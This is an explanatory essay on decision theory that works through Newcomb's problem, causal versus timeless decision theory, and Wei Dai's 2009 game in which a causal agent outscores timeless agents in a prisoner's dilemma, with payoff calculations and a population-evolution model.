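# Can a timeless decision theory agent gain by two-boxing in a population that includes causal agents?

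## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and two decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Decision theorists mostly agree that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use, but the disagreement only matters in unusual situations, where another party has predicted your choice or reasons the same way you do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969.

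Omega, a reliable and truthful predictor, puts two boxes in front of you. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, Omega predicted what you would do, and it put the million in box B only if it expected you to take B alone. It won't touch the boxes again, and you know all of this.

Write A and B for the sums as well as the boxes, so A = $1,000 and B = $1,000,000, and suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability p whichever choice you make. A one-boxer finds box B full with probability p. A two-boxer always gets A, and gets B on top only when Omega has made a mistake. The expected payoffs are:

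- One-boxing: p × B
- Two-boxing: A + (1 − p) × B

| Omega's accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p × B > A + (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > 1/2 + A/(2B). With these sums, the threshold is 0.5005, so Omega needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about whether an agent should base its choice on these expected payoffs.

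### Why causal decision theory takes both boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. For a CDT agent, the table above uses the wrong probabilities, because the agent's choice can't change whether the million is in the box. If f is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth f × B and two-boxing is worth A + f × B, so two-boxing is better by A for every value of f.

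In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) presents this argument fairly, although he rejects it. He asks the reader to imagine that box B has no back and that a friend is standing behind it. The friend sees either a million dollars or an empty box. In both cases, the reader would leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only box B.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment that would measure the CDT figures. You would find agents like yourself and assign each of them a choice at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. The two-boxers would finish $1,000 ahead on average, because random assignment breaks the link between the choice and the prediction. The figures in the table are what you would observe if people made their own choices. Both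 sets of figures are valid answers to different questions, and CDT is committed to using the experimental ones.

Newcomb's problem is embarrassing for CDT because its followers leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with a million. CDT's defenders usually reply that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality, which is hardly the rational agent's fault. Whether that excuse is fair became a long dispute.

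A CDT agent who hears about the game before Omega makes its prediction will want to bind itself to one-boxing, because binding itself at that point causes Omega to fill the box. If it has no chance to bind itself, it will two-box after the prediction. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the timing of the agent's decision differs.

### How timeless decision theory computes

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt at a repair. He first sketched it in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where the short version begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That sentence is hard to understand on its own, and the post leads up to it with an example about two calculators.

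Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both working out 123 × 456. You have inspected both completely and trust them, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself, so you don't know what either will show. If somebody then tells you that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude at once that the one on Venus does too, before any light could have crossed between the planets.

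This is a problem for a standard causal graph, a diagram in which nodes represent events and arrows run from causes to effects. If neither of two events affects the other and you know everything that feeds into both, you should learn nothing about one from the other. This holds for a pair of sealed envelopes sent from Earth to the two planets, if you fully inspected both at the start. But even when you know the initial states of the calculators, you can still learn the result on Venus from the result on Mars.

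Yudkowsky's fix is to add a node for the unknown answer to 123 × 456, with an arrow from it to each display. Within the graph, this node behaves like a common cause. If the calculators were slightly unreliable, and two of three showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would reason back from the displays to the answer and bet on 56,088. The 2010 paper makes the same point with a different multiplication and explicit odds. If you think two candidate answers are equally likely, you should assign a 50% probability to both displays showing the first candidate, not the 25% you would get by treating the displays as independent. The node stands for a gap in your knowledge of arithmetic, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that numbers physically act on the calculators.

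When an agent runs a decision algorithm, its choice is the output of a computation, and it doesn't know that output until it has finished deliberating. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes timeless decision theory (TDT) as an addendum to causal decision theory (CDT). A TDT agent adds a node to its causal graph for the output of its own algorithm and draws an arrow from that node to every place where the algorithm runs. It then treats the new node as its choice and calculates as a CDT agent would.

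With the symbols lightly changed to keep them apart from the boxes, the decision formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is:

argmax over a of Σₒ Utility(o) × Pr(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe)

Reading it piece by piece:

- a is one of the available actions, and "argmax over a" picks the action with the highest total.
- o is a possible outcome, Utility(o) is how much the agent values it, and Σₒ adds up over all outcomes.
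- Pr is a probability.
- "This computation yields a" is the new node taking the value a. The word "this" makes the formula refer to itself, which takes a self-reference trick borrowed from Gödel.
- □→ is a counterfactual: if the left side held, the right side would follow. To evaluate it, the agent cuts any arrows leading into the node, sets the node to a, and lets the change run down the graph.
- "| rest of universe" means given everything else the agent knows about its situation.

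A CDT agent could use nearly the same formula, replacing "this computation yields a" with "I, here and now, physically do a".

In Newcomb's problem, if Omega predicts you by simulating an exact copy of you, the node for your algorithm has one arrow to the copy and another to you. If the node is set to "one-box", the copy takes one box, Omega fills box B, and you collect $1,000,000. If it is set to "two-box", the copy takes both, Omega leaves box B empty, and you collect $1,000. So a TDT agent one-boxes. If Omega is fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from your computation to Omega's forecast that transmits the answer with high probability instead of certainty, though he concedes that this part is somewhat ad hoc. If that probability is p, the formula gives p × B for one-boxing and A + (1 − p) × B for two-boxing, the same figures as in the table.

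Linked agents are agents whose choices must agree because they run the same algorithm on the same problem. A CDT agent considers what would happen if it alone changed its choice while its copies chose as before. A TDT agent considers what would happen if the algorithm's output changed, which would change the choices of all the linked agents together. Yudkowsky objects that the CDT agent imagines a world it already knows to be inconsistent, in which one computation gives two different answers. TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds, since they consider options that their algorithm won't select, but they don't yet know which of those worlds are impossible.

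TDT differs from a third theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), which roughly recommends following correlations wherever they lead. EDT agents pick the act they would be gladdest to learn they had picked, and they one-box too. Yudkowsky distinguishes the theories with a hypothetical medical case in which 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, against 10% of people who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum, but chewing gum is protective. It cuts the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. On the usual reading, an EDT agent avoids gum because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene, though some defenders of EDT dispute this. A TDT agent chews because no arrow in its causal graph runs from the output of its algorithm to its genes, so setting that output doesn't change them.

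All of this depends on putting the arrows in the right places, which is the weakest part of the theory. Exact copies are easy to handle, but for two people who merely studied decision theory at the same college, it's much less clear whether their choices should share one node or have two. Altair lists the placement of these nodes among TDT's open problems. MacDermott and colleagues raise a similar worry about a later relative of TDT, that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn from observation and experiment what follows from changing an algorithm's output.

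Two theories related to TDT also come up often. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Unlike a TDT agent, a UDT agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and does not revise that policy once an observation comes in. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed later, combines this "updatelessness", as MacDermott and colleagues call it, with TDT's idea of choosing for every instance of the algorithm at once.

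### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Predictors like Omega are in short supply, and it would be reasonable to wonder whether any of this matters without one. The prisoner's dilemma suggests that it does. Two players each choose, once and without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector), and requires that T > R > P > S. Wei Dai used the values 6, 5, 1 and 0 in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2009 post, and they are convenient ones. Your own payoffs are then:

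| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 6 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns you one more point whether the other player cooperates (6 instead of 5) or defects (1 instead of 0). A CDT agent therefore defects against everybody. Two CDT agents get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

Suppose, though, that the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical situation. You will both do the same thing, so the outcomes worth 6 and 0 can't happen, and you get 5 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. A CDT agent defects even here, because its choice has no causal influence on the copy's. A TDT agent's model has one node that determines both choices. Setting that node to "cooperate" gives 5 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

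Douglas Hofstadter argued for this sort of cooperation in the 1980s under the name "superrationality". He reasoned that people who think equally well about the same symmetrical problem should expect to reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best if everyone picks it. Altair says Hofstadter's idea inspired TDT, and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of it.

David Lewis argued in "Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem" (1979) that the dilemma is an instance of Newcomb's problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the translation. Each player has a box A containing the sum A, and a box B that contains the sum B only if the *other* player leaves box A behind. Cooperating means taking only box B, and defecting means taking both. If both players cooperate, each gets B. If both defect, each gets A. A lone defector gets A + B and a lone cooperator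 gets nothing. These payoffs have the order a prisoner's dilemma requires as long as B > A > 0. The other player's move determines whether box B is full, as Omega's prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

Dai's payoffs fit this pattern with A = 1 and B = 5, so the earlier formula applies. If the other player matches your move with probability p, the expected payoff is 5p for cooperating and p × 1 + (1 − p) × 6 = 6 − 5p for defecting. Cooperating is better when p > 0.6, which is the earlier threshold, 1/2 + A/(2B), with the new numbers. This is well above the accuracy Omega needed, because the temptation is now a fifth of the prize instead of a thousandth.

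Lewis took the parallel to show that cases in which causal and evidential reasoning disagree aren't so unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as philosophers who think the two puzzles differ in important ways. Even so, the comparison of CDT with TDT depends mostly on the match in payoffs.

TDT is still not a generally cooperative theory. Altair notes that if the other player's reasoning has nothing to do with yours, setting your node changes only your own move, so the argument for defecting applies in full. A TDT agent also defects against an opponent who will cooperate no matter what, and receives 6.

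### Where timeless decision theory is supposed to win

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky limits his claim for TDT to problems where "your payoff is determined by the type of decision you make" and the algorithm behind the decision makes no further difference. He says that on these problems TDT agents behave in the reflectively consistent way, meaning that they would not want to swap their algorithm for another.

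In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if your payoff depends on no fact about you except what you choose, or would choose, in the decisions you face. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the payoff depends on your choice, both when Omega fills the box and when you pick up the boxes, and not on your reasons for it. Every such problem has a single list that matches each choice to an expected payoff, and the list is the same for all agents. An agent that knows the list and makes the choice with the highest expected payoff can't be systematically outperformed, because any rival either makes an equally good choice or does worse. Yudkowsky calls this agent Gloria and argues that a TDT agent with full knowledge of such a problem does what Gloria does.

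The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definition, and it's easy to find cases that the definition leaves out. For example, it excludes a predictor who empties TDT agents' boxes regardless of what they choose. It also excludes Nozick's original version of the problem, in which the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin, so the payoff depends partly on how you choose. Yudkowsky omits this condition. CDT also does as well as any other theory when your payoff depends only on acts that you have already performed, with no predictions involved. A TDT agent makes the same choices in those cases.

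The word "your" in the condition also matters. In Newcomb's problem Omega responds to your decision, and in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy the other player's move matches your decision. Suppose Omega fills your box according to what some other member of the population would do. If that member is a TDT agent facing the same problem, your decisions are linked, and one-boxing still goes together with a full box. If that member is a CDT agent, your box is empty whatever you do, and one-boxing forfeits $1,000. Does one-boxing still earn more when the predictor looks at somebody else, who may be a causal agent?

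## 2009: one causal agent among timeless agents in a prisoner's dilemma

This question first arose as a prisoner's dilemma. In Lewis's translation, if you draw an opponent at random from a mixed population, that opponent's move decides whether your box B is full. On 19 August 2009, Wei Dai described a game of this kind in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He presented it as a simple example where TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins, and he later called it 2TDT-1CDT.

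### Dai's three-player game

In Dai's problem, Omega owns two programs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One is designed to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other as many staples. You submit a third program. You know how Omega's programs work, and Omega shows them your source code. Omega then picks two of the three programs at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0. The TDT programs know what your program would do, but no player knows which of the others it is facing. What program should you submit?

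The strange goals make this what LessWrong readers call a "true" prisoner's dilemma. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the opponent is a paperclip maximizer that cares as little about human deaths as we care about paperclips, though both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. So if Omega's programs cooperate, it isn't out of sympathy. Dai assumes the two players are linked even though they want different things.

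Suppose you submit a CDT program, which will defect against anybody. When Omega picks one of its own programs to play, that program has a 1/2 chance of facing the other TDT program, which will make the same move, and a 1/2 chance of facing yours. Its expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 0 = 2.5
- Defect: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1

Both TDT programs therefore cooperate. Your CDT program meets only cooperators, so it gets 6 whenever it plays. If you submit a TDT program instead, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. Submitting the CDT program is therefore better, and Dai notes that this is true whether you follow CDT or TDT yourself. The two theories agree because Omega gives your code to the other players, so your choice of program causally affects their moves.

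Submitting CDT gains you one point per game, but Omega's programs then average 2.5 points per game instead of the 5 they could have had. Each program has a 2/3 chance of playing, so your expected payoff rises by 2/3 of a point and each of theirs falls by 5/3.

Dai then drops the submission stage. Suppose you are a TDT agent who plays the game yourself and can rewrite your code beforehand. Omega's programs can't rewrite theirs, so your decision to rewrite yours isn't linked to any similar decision by them. If the stakes are high enough, you would turn yourself into an agent that defects. But TDT was supposed to be reflectively consistent on problems where your payoff depends only on the type of decision you make, so this shouldn't happen. Dai asks whether he has found a counterexample or whether his game falls outside that class of problems.

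### The same game in a large population

In 2023, Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* described the game again for a population. Most of the agents run TDT or UDT, a few run CDT, and nobody knows which are which. They pair up at random and play once. Dai writes that the CDT agents do better and asks what this implies. He doesn't work out the payoffs, but they are easy to calculate.

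Let q be the share of TDT agents, and assume that they are all linked and that everybody knows q. If the TDT agents cooperate, the expected payoffs are:

- TDT agent: q × R + (1 − q) × S
- CDT agent: q × T + (1 − q) × P

If the TDT agents defect, everyone gets P. So TDT agents cooperate when qR + (1 − q)S > P, or q > (P − S)/(R − S). With Dai's payoffs, this condition is 5q > 1, so the threshold is 0.2. Above it, a TDT agent gets 5q and a CDT agent gets 6q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5q.

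| TDT share q | TDT agents' move | TDT payoff | CDT payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Cooperate | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Cooperate | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | Cooperate | 4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | Cooperate | 4.95 | 5.95 |

Once the TDT agents cooperate, the CDT agents are ahead by 1 at every value of q, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whether the opponent cooperates (T − R = 1) or defects (P − S = 1). With other payoffs the lead is q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S), which varies with q but is always positive.

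If everybody defected, each agent would get 1. Compared with that, the TDT agents' cooperation raises each TDT agent's payoff by 5q − 1 and each CDT agent's by 5q. At q = 0.3 the gains are 0.5 and 1.5, so the CDT agents gain three times as much even though they don't cooperate. At q = 0.99 the gains are 3.95 and 4.95, and the difference looks minor. Just above the threshold, TDT agents gain almost nothing from cooperating, while each CDT agent gains a full point.

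A TDT agent would gain 1 by defecting if its copies went on cooperating, since it would get 1 + 5q, like a CDT agent, instead of 5q. But a TDT agent thinks it can defect only if the algorithm does, in which case every linked agent also defects and each gets 1. At q = 0.9, cooperating gives the agent 4.5, defecting alone would give it 5.5, and defecting together would give it 1. Below q = 0.2, defecting together gives more than cooperating, so the TDT agents already defect.

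The CDT agents have a similar problem. If every agent used TDT, each would get 5. A CDT agent gets 1 + 5q, which is more than 5 only when q is above 0.8. At q = 0.5, the CDT agents get 3.5 each and would be better off if they all switched to TDT, but a CDT agent that switches alone loses a point. When q is between 0.2 and 0.8, choosing a decision theory is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma.

The CDT agents' lead is larger in small populations because no agent plays against itself. With N agents, k of them TDT, a TDT agent meets another TDT agent with probability (k − 1)/(N − 1), and a CDT agent meets one with probability k/(N − 1). With Dai's payoffs, the lead is 1 + 5/(N − 1). For his three players it is 3.5 (6 minus 2.5), and for a hundred players it is about 1.05.

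### Whether the game belongs to TDT's problem class

Yudkowsky called the game an interesting dilemma. He first replied that, if he wanted to defend his original claim, he would say the game fell outside the class of problems the claim covered. That class was meant for cases where Omega responds directly to what you do. The TDT programs in Dai's game instead respond to how your decision depends on theirs, so two algorithms that make the same move can face different payoffs.

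The third player's payoffs bear this out:

| Third program | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to Omega's two programs | 5 | 1 |
| Not linked to them | 5 | 6 |

If a linked program defects, the other two defect as well and it gets 1, whereas an unlinked program can defect and still meet cooperators. An unlinked cooperator gets 5. TDT agents exploit unconditional cooperators when they can, but here defecting would give Omega's programs only 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 6 = 3.5 each, while cooperating gives them 5.

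Yudkowsky is right by the terms of his claim. The payoff for defecting depends on something other than the decision to defect, so the game isn't a counterexample. A TDT agent choosing which program to submit doesn't lose either, since it submits the CDT program and collects 6 like any other agent. But this defence narrows the claim. It excludes every game in which some of the other players are linked to you and not to your rivals, and a TDT agent in a population of TDT agents and others will be in such games all the time. It also doesn't explain why a CDT agent should want to become a TDT agent, which was Dai's main question.

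### The card marked "D"

Yudkowsky next argued that Dai had reduced the game to a prisoner's dilemma with some chance of playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If that chance is low enough, a population of TDT agents will keep cooperating. The cardboard will then get the highest score, but that doesn't make it smarter or more rational than the TDT agents.

Yudkowsky saw a possible objection to this argument. A card reading "only take box B" beats every CDT agent at Newcomb's problem, and he does hold that against CDT, so he had to explain why a card's winnings should count in one game but not the other. He answered by asking who writes the card, and why they write that one instead of another. A card with no author can't adapt when the situation gets more complicated. If you are the author, you chose "D" because you expected the TDT programs to cooperate anyway, and Yudkowsky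 says that reasoning about how they would respond to your choice of algorithm is what a TDT agent does. He thought Dai was using that reasoning to pick the card and then treating the card as if it had no author.

A card marked "D" would also get 6 points, so nothing clever about CDT earns them. But that argument doesn't give you a reason to submit anything else. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners" and wanted an explanation of why it was a reasonable outcome. He was uneasy about asking, because two-boxers also ask why the one-boxers, who look stupid to them, keep winning. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had yet convinced him that TDT had this problem.

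In 2023, a commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* made the argument again using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Any sane agent swerves if the other car is driven by a rock that can only go straight. If some ideal theory gave a unique answer in every game, two of its followers would have to get equal results against each other at chicken, so the rock, whose sane opponents always swerve, would do better than the ideal theory. The commenter concluded that no theory can do best against every opponent. Dai objected that a rock isn't a decision theory. His puzzle concerns a CDT agent that considers becoming more like a UDT agent and, for seemingly good reasons, prefers not to.

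A lone CDT agent can outscore TDT agents, but the reverse isn't true. A single TDT program playing with two CDT programs would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects, and all three get 1.

### Small groups that defect

Yudkowsky conceded that in marginal cases a small group might defect while a large linked group cooperates, which bears more directly on whether TDT agents themselves might defect. Your defection makes it much more likely that your opponent defects too if you belong to the large group, but only slightly more likely if you belong to a small group that isn't linked to it.

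He gave no numbers, but Dai's payoffs are enough to work out an example. Suppose that a linked group makes up a share s of the population, that nobody can recognise its members, and that everyone else cooperates regardless. If the group cooperates, its members get 5 each. If it defects, they get 1 against each other and 6 against everyone else, for an average of s × 1 + (1 − s) × 6 = 6 − 5s. Defecting is therefore better for the group when s is below 0.2. A group with a tenth of the population would get 5.5 each by defecting, and the other nine tenths would still prefer to cooperate, since that gives them 4.5 each instead of 1.

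Any agents that can defect without the majority defecting too can gain the same advantage, whether or not they use CDT. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, showed this with a variant called LDT-Prime, which isn't linked to the other players and does as well as the CDT agent. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter wrote that it is always profitable to be in a position where others think their choices are linked to yours and you know that they aren't. That's true, but the others don't have to be mistaken. The TDT agents in the population above can know exactly how many CDT agents there are and still do best by cooperating.

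Yudkowsky thought a TDT agent could not get into a small group on purpose. If all the small groups reason that they should defect because they are small, their decisions are linked, and together they form a large group. For example, if a population is split into ten equal groups and each concludes that a group of its size should defect, everyone defects and gets 1.

It doesn't help to use a random number either, because the decision to consult one is itself something the linked agents will share. Suppose that everyone in an all-TDT population defects with probability d, each using their own private dice. The average payoff is:

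5(1 − d)² + 6d(1 − d) + d² = 5 − 4d

The agents whose dice roll makes them defect get one point more than the rest, but the average falls as soon as d is above zero, and is 4.6 at d = 0.1. Yudkowsky described the lack of a link as a nonrenewable resource. You can't create it by adding noise, though you might preserve some that you already have. He also said that his understanding of all this was shaky and that he wouldn't dare to try most of it in real life.

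The same reasoning makes Dai's original game look odd. If submitting a CDT program is always sensible, Yudkowsky asked, how did Omega's two TDT programs get there, unless Omega put them there? Three linked submitters would get 1 each if they all followed Dai's advice and submitted CDT programs, but 5 each if they all submitted TDT programs.

Dai had another example that was harder to dismiss, because all three players, here called Ann, Ben and Cat, are TDT agents. They are identical except for their beliefs about how they are linked. Ann and Ben believe that they are completely linked to each other, and all three believe that Cat is linked to nobody. Cat therefore defects, while Ann and Ben make the same calculation as Omega's programs and cooperate. Ann and Ben get 2.5 each, and Cat gets 6. Their beliefs turn out to be correct, and beliefs less extreme than 100% and 0% would have the same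 result as long as they stayed on the same sides of the threshold for cooperation. Cat is therefore a TDT agent that gains by defecting, provided that its belief is somehow justified. Dai could only suggest that the three might start with different intuitions about their links, which would make them compute different things and so create the differences they believed in.

Yudkowsky asked why Ann and Ben couldn't make their cooperation conditional on Cat's. Dai replied that they don't expect Cat to respond, so they gain nothing by making it conditional. They then disagreed about the starting point. Yudkowsky imagined all three starting in mutual defection with 1 point each, which gives everyone, including Cat, a strong motive to create links and reach 5. In his view, if Ann and Ben cooperated without demanding anything of Cat, it would be like cooperating unilaterally. Dai imagined Ann and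 Ben already cooperating, so that Cat has 6 points and would lose one by joining them.

Dai agreed that Yudkowsky's picture looked reasonable, but he asked how agents would create links. The two ways he could think of were for agents to all converge on the same obvious decision theory, or to deliberately make their moves conditional on one another's. Neither seemed very powerful to him compared with the ability to prove what code you run. Agents with the same theory can still differ in their heuristics, priors and goals, and a small group may not want to be linked to a large one.

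### Punishing the person who submits CDT

Yudkowsky also suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever you submit a CDT program, to give you a reason to submit a TDT program. If you believe they will do this, you expect 1 from submitting CDT and 5 from submitting TDT, so you submit TDT. Everybody then gets 5, and the programs never have to carry out the threat. If you submit CDT anyway, they have to carry it out and get 1 instead of 2.5.

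Dai admitted that the game then has at least two equilibria, meaning stable combinations of strategies. In one, you submit CDT and the programs tolerate it, and in the other, their threat deters you from submitting it. He asked whether there was any way to select between them. He then tried to rule out the threat by changing the rules so that Omega would write its programs after receiving yours. It would build your program's code into their beliefs as a given, so they would never be told about you. Yudkowsky answered that they could still infer that somebody like you existed, because somebody must have chosen a program that always defects. Dai accepted that this made the example less convincing.

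Yudkowsky thought that TDT agents in a large population might raise the share of cooperators they require before they will cooperate themselves. Suppose they require 95%. A linked group with a tenth of the population would know that if it defected, everyone would get 1, so it would cooperate and get 5. But if the group defected anyway, the TDT agents would get 1 each when they could have had 4.5 by cooperating. Yudkowsky said he was highly unsure about this idea because it depends on whose policy comes first. The group could equally well decide to defect no matter what, leaving the TDT agents to choose between cooperating for 4.5 and defecting for 1.

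### Rewriting yourself, and who moves first

In Dai's third version, you play for yourself. Omega's programs read your code and move first, and you see your opponent's move before choosing yours. If you are a CDT agent, you defect because your opponent's move is already fixed. Omega's programs predict this and cooperate, because they still prefer a payoff of 2.5 to a payoff of 1. Dai argued that a TDT agent in your position would turn itself into a CDT agent before the game began.

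Yudkowsky said that a TDT agent should never want to become a CDT agent. Anything that gives it a reason to do so should make it simply defect, without modifying itself, because a timeless theory is supposed to give the same answer at different times. He wrote that he would be "in trouble" if Dai could find a case where this failed without making the payoffs depend directly on the algorithm.

Dai answered that rewriting yourself as a CDT agent hides the fact that you used to be a TDT agent. Omega's programs read your code, so they can treat a TDT agent that plans to defect differently from an agent that has always followed CDT. If you rewrite yourself before they look, they can't tell the two apart. They could threaten to defect against any CDT code they see, but the threat isn't very credible if everyone knows that Omega mostly invites CDT agents, because carrying it out would mostly hurt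 players it could never have deterred.

Dai didn't say what "mostly" means, but we can work it out from his payoffs. Let m be the share of invited players who were CDT agents from the start, and suppose the rest are TDT agents who will disguise themselves unless the threat stops them. If Omega's programs tolerate CDT code, they always get 2.5. If they punish it, they get 1 against the original CDT agents and 5 with the TDT agents they have deterred, which averages 5 − 4m. Punishing is therefore better for them when m is below 0.625, and above that the disguise is safe. Another commenter argued more generally that looking like a CDT agent doesn't protect you if others can guess why you look like one. The more agents adopt the disguise, the less it is worth, so they would have to decide among themselves who uses it.

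Dai thought this was a step towards a theory of how TDT agents bargain, but he was concerned with whether people who aren't yet TDT agents should want to become them. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to avoid losing. Dai suggested that a TDT agent would be worse in this respect if it wouldn't rewrite itself to win his game. He asked Yudkowsky whether it was better to be reflectively consistent or to win, if an agent couldn't do both.

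Most of these arguments depend on who moves first, which the order in time doesn't settle when agents can predict one another. Dai proposed a "logical order" based on the ability to simulate. Suppose a strong agent can simulate a weak one, but not the other way round. The weak agent can treat the strong agent's decision as a response to its own, while the strong agent has to take the weak agent's decision as given. The weak agent therefore moves first in the logical order, even if it acts later. In chicken this is a big advantage, because the weak agent can throw its steering wheel out of the window and count on the strong agent to notice.

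That would mean that extra computing power can hurt an agent, which Yudkowsky wasn't willing to accept in a theory of rationality. He argued that an agent can always leave some of its computing power unused, so regretting having too much is a sure sign of reflective inconsistency. Dai replied that a TDT agent can't always do this, because its opponents might make the same decision or might not trust it. But an agent that lacks the power, and whose opponent knows this, seemed to him to have the advantage of moving first. Other commenters pointed out that moving second is often better. For example, a general wants to know the enemy's plan, a buyer may want the seller to name a price first, and nobody wants to go first at rock-paper-scissors. Dai agreed. Yudkowsky doubted that the order was fixed. He argued that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be. He also found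 it strange to imagine agents competing to be stupid, since an agent too weak to simulate a simple TDT decision can't use TDT itself.

Dai then found a problem case for his own theory, UDT. Two UDT-like agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. A UDT agent doesn't revise its policy after an observation, so their decisions stay linked and both can cooperate. But if the second agent is powerful enough to compute the first one's move exactly by simulating it, it has no uncertainty about that move, and Dai reasoned that without uncertainty there is no correlation. The second agent defects, the first one expects this and defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 5. When a commenter asked why the second agent would provoke such a result, Dai said that it had no choice, because in his formulation a subroutine that he treated as a black box decides whether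 to run the simulation. He counted the case among his unsolved problems.

In the three-player game, a CDT program moves logically first because it defects whatever it believes about the others, and Omega's programs can only adjust to that. Yudkowsky accepted this description and said that, in exchange, CDT loses at Newcomb's problem. He called his theory's incomplete account of logical order "the real key issue". Dai agreed that it was an important part of the problem but guessed that solving it wouldn't eliminate the stupid winners.

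### A child born with CDT

Several of Yudkowsky's replies assume that somebody chose to enter a CDT agent in the game, such as someone who wrote the card or someone who might respond to a threat. A commenter called cousin_it proposed a case in which nobody makes that choice. Two parallel universes each have a large population of TDT agents, and in each a child is born who looks like everyone else. Alice is a TDT agent, and Bob, because of a random mutation, follows CDT. Both grow up and play many prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours, never knowing what kind of agent they are playing against. Alice gets 5 a game and Bob gets 6.

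No threat could have deterred the mutation, and Bob's neighbours can't single him out for punishment afterwards. To punish him, they would have to defect against everybody, which would cut their own payoffs from 5 to 1. That isn't worthwhile, because in a town of a thousand other people each of them meets Bob in about one game in a thousand, which lowers their average payoff by only 0.005. The total damage is larger than it looks to any one of them, because each time Bob plays, he gains 1 point over what Alice would have had and his opponent loses 5.

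Yudkowsky's first reply still applies, since Bob gets 6 by defecting, whereas Alice would get 1 because her neighbours would defect along with her. His remark about small groups also applies, because Bob is a group of one and never had to leave a larger group to become one. Neither reply raises Alice's payoff. cousin_it then asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. The payoffs don't limit it until Bobs make up four fifths of the population, when the TDT agents stop cooperating and everybody gets 1. Until then, a newborn Bob can expect one point more per game than a newborn Alice.

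## 2011: populations in which winnings become offspring

A CDT agent born into a town of TDT agents earns one more point per game than its neighbours. If points turn into offspring, CDT agents will become more common. Evolutionary game theory studies cases like this, in which members of a population play a game against each other, those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit their parents' strategy.

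### A ceiling for TDT agents in the blind game

Take Dai's two-player game, in which nobody knows what kind of agent they are facing, with payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0. Suppose that each point is one child with its parent's decision theory, and that the parents die before the children play. Above a TDT share of 0.2 the TDT agents cooperate, so a TDT agent has 5q children, a CDT agent has 1 + 5q, and the average is 1 + 4q. The TDT share in the next generation is therefore:

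q × 5q / (1 + 4q)

This is lower than q as long as there are any CDT agents, because 5q is less than 1 + 4q for every q below 1. A population that starts with 1% CDT agents develops like this:

| Generation | TDT share | Average children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.96 |
| 10 | 94% | 4.75 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.57 |
| 22 | 50% | 3.02 |
| 25 | 24% | 1.94 |
| 26 | 14% | 1 |

In generation 26 the TDT agents' share is below their threshold of 0.2, so they defect, everyone has one child, and the shares stop changing. Their share falls below 0.2 only because all the parents die at once in this model. If a few died at a time, the decline would stop at 0.2.

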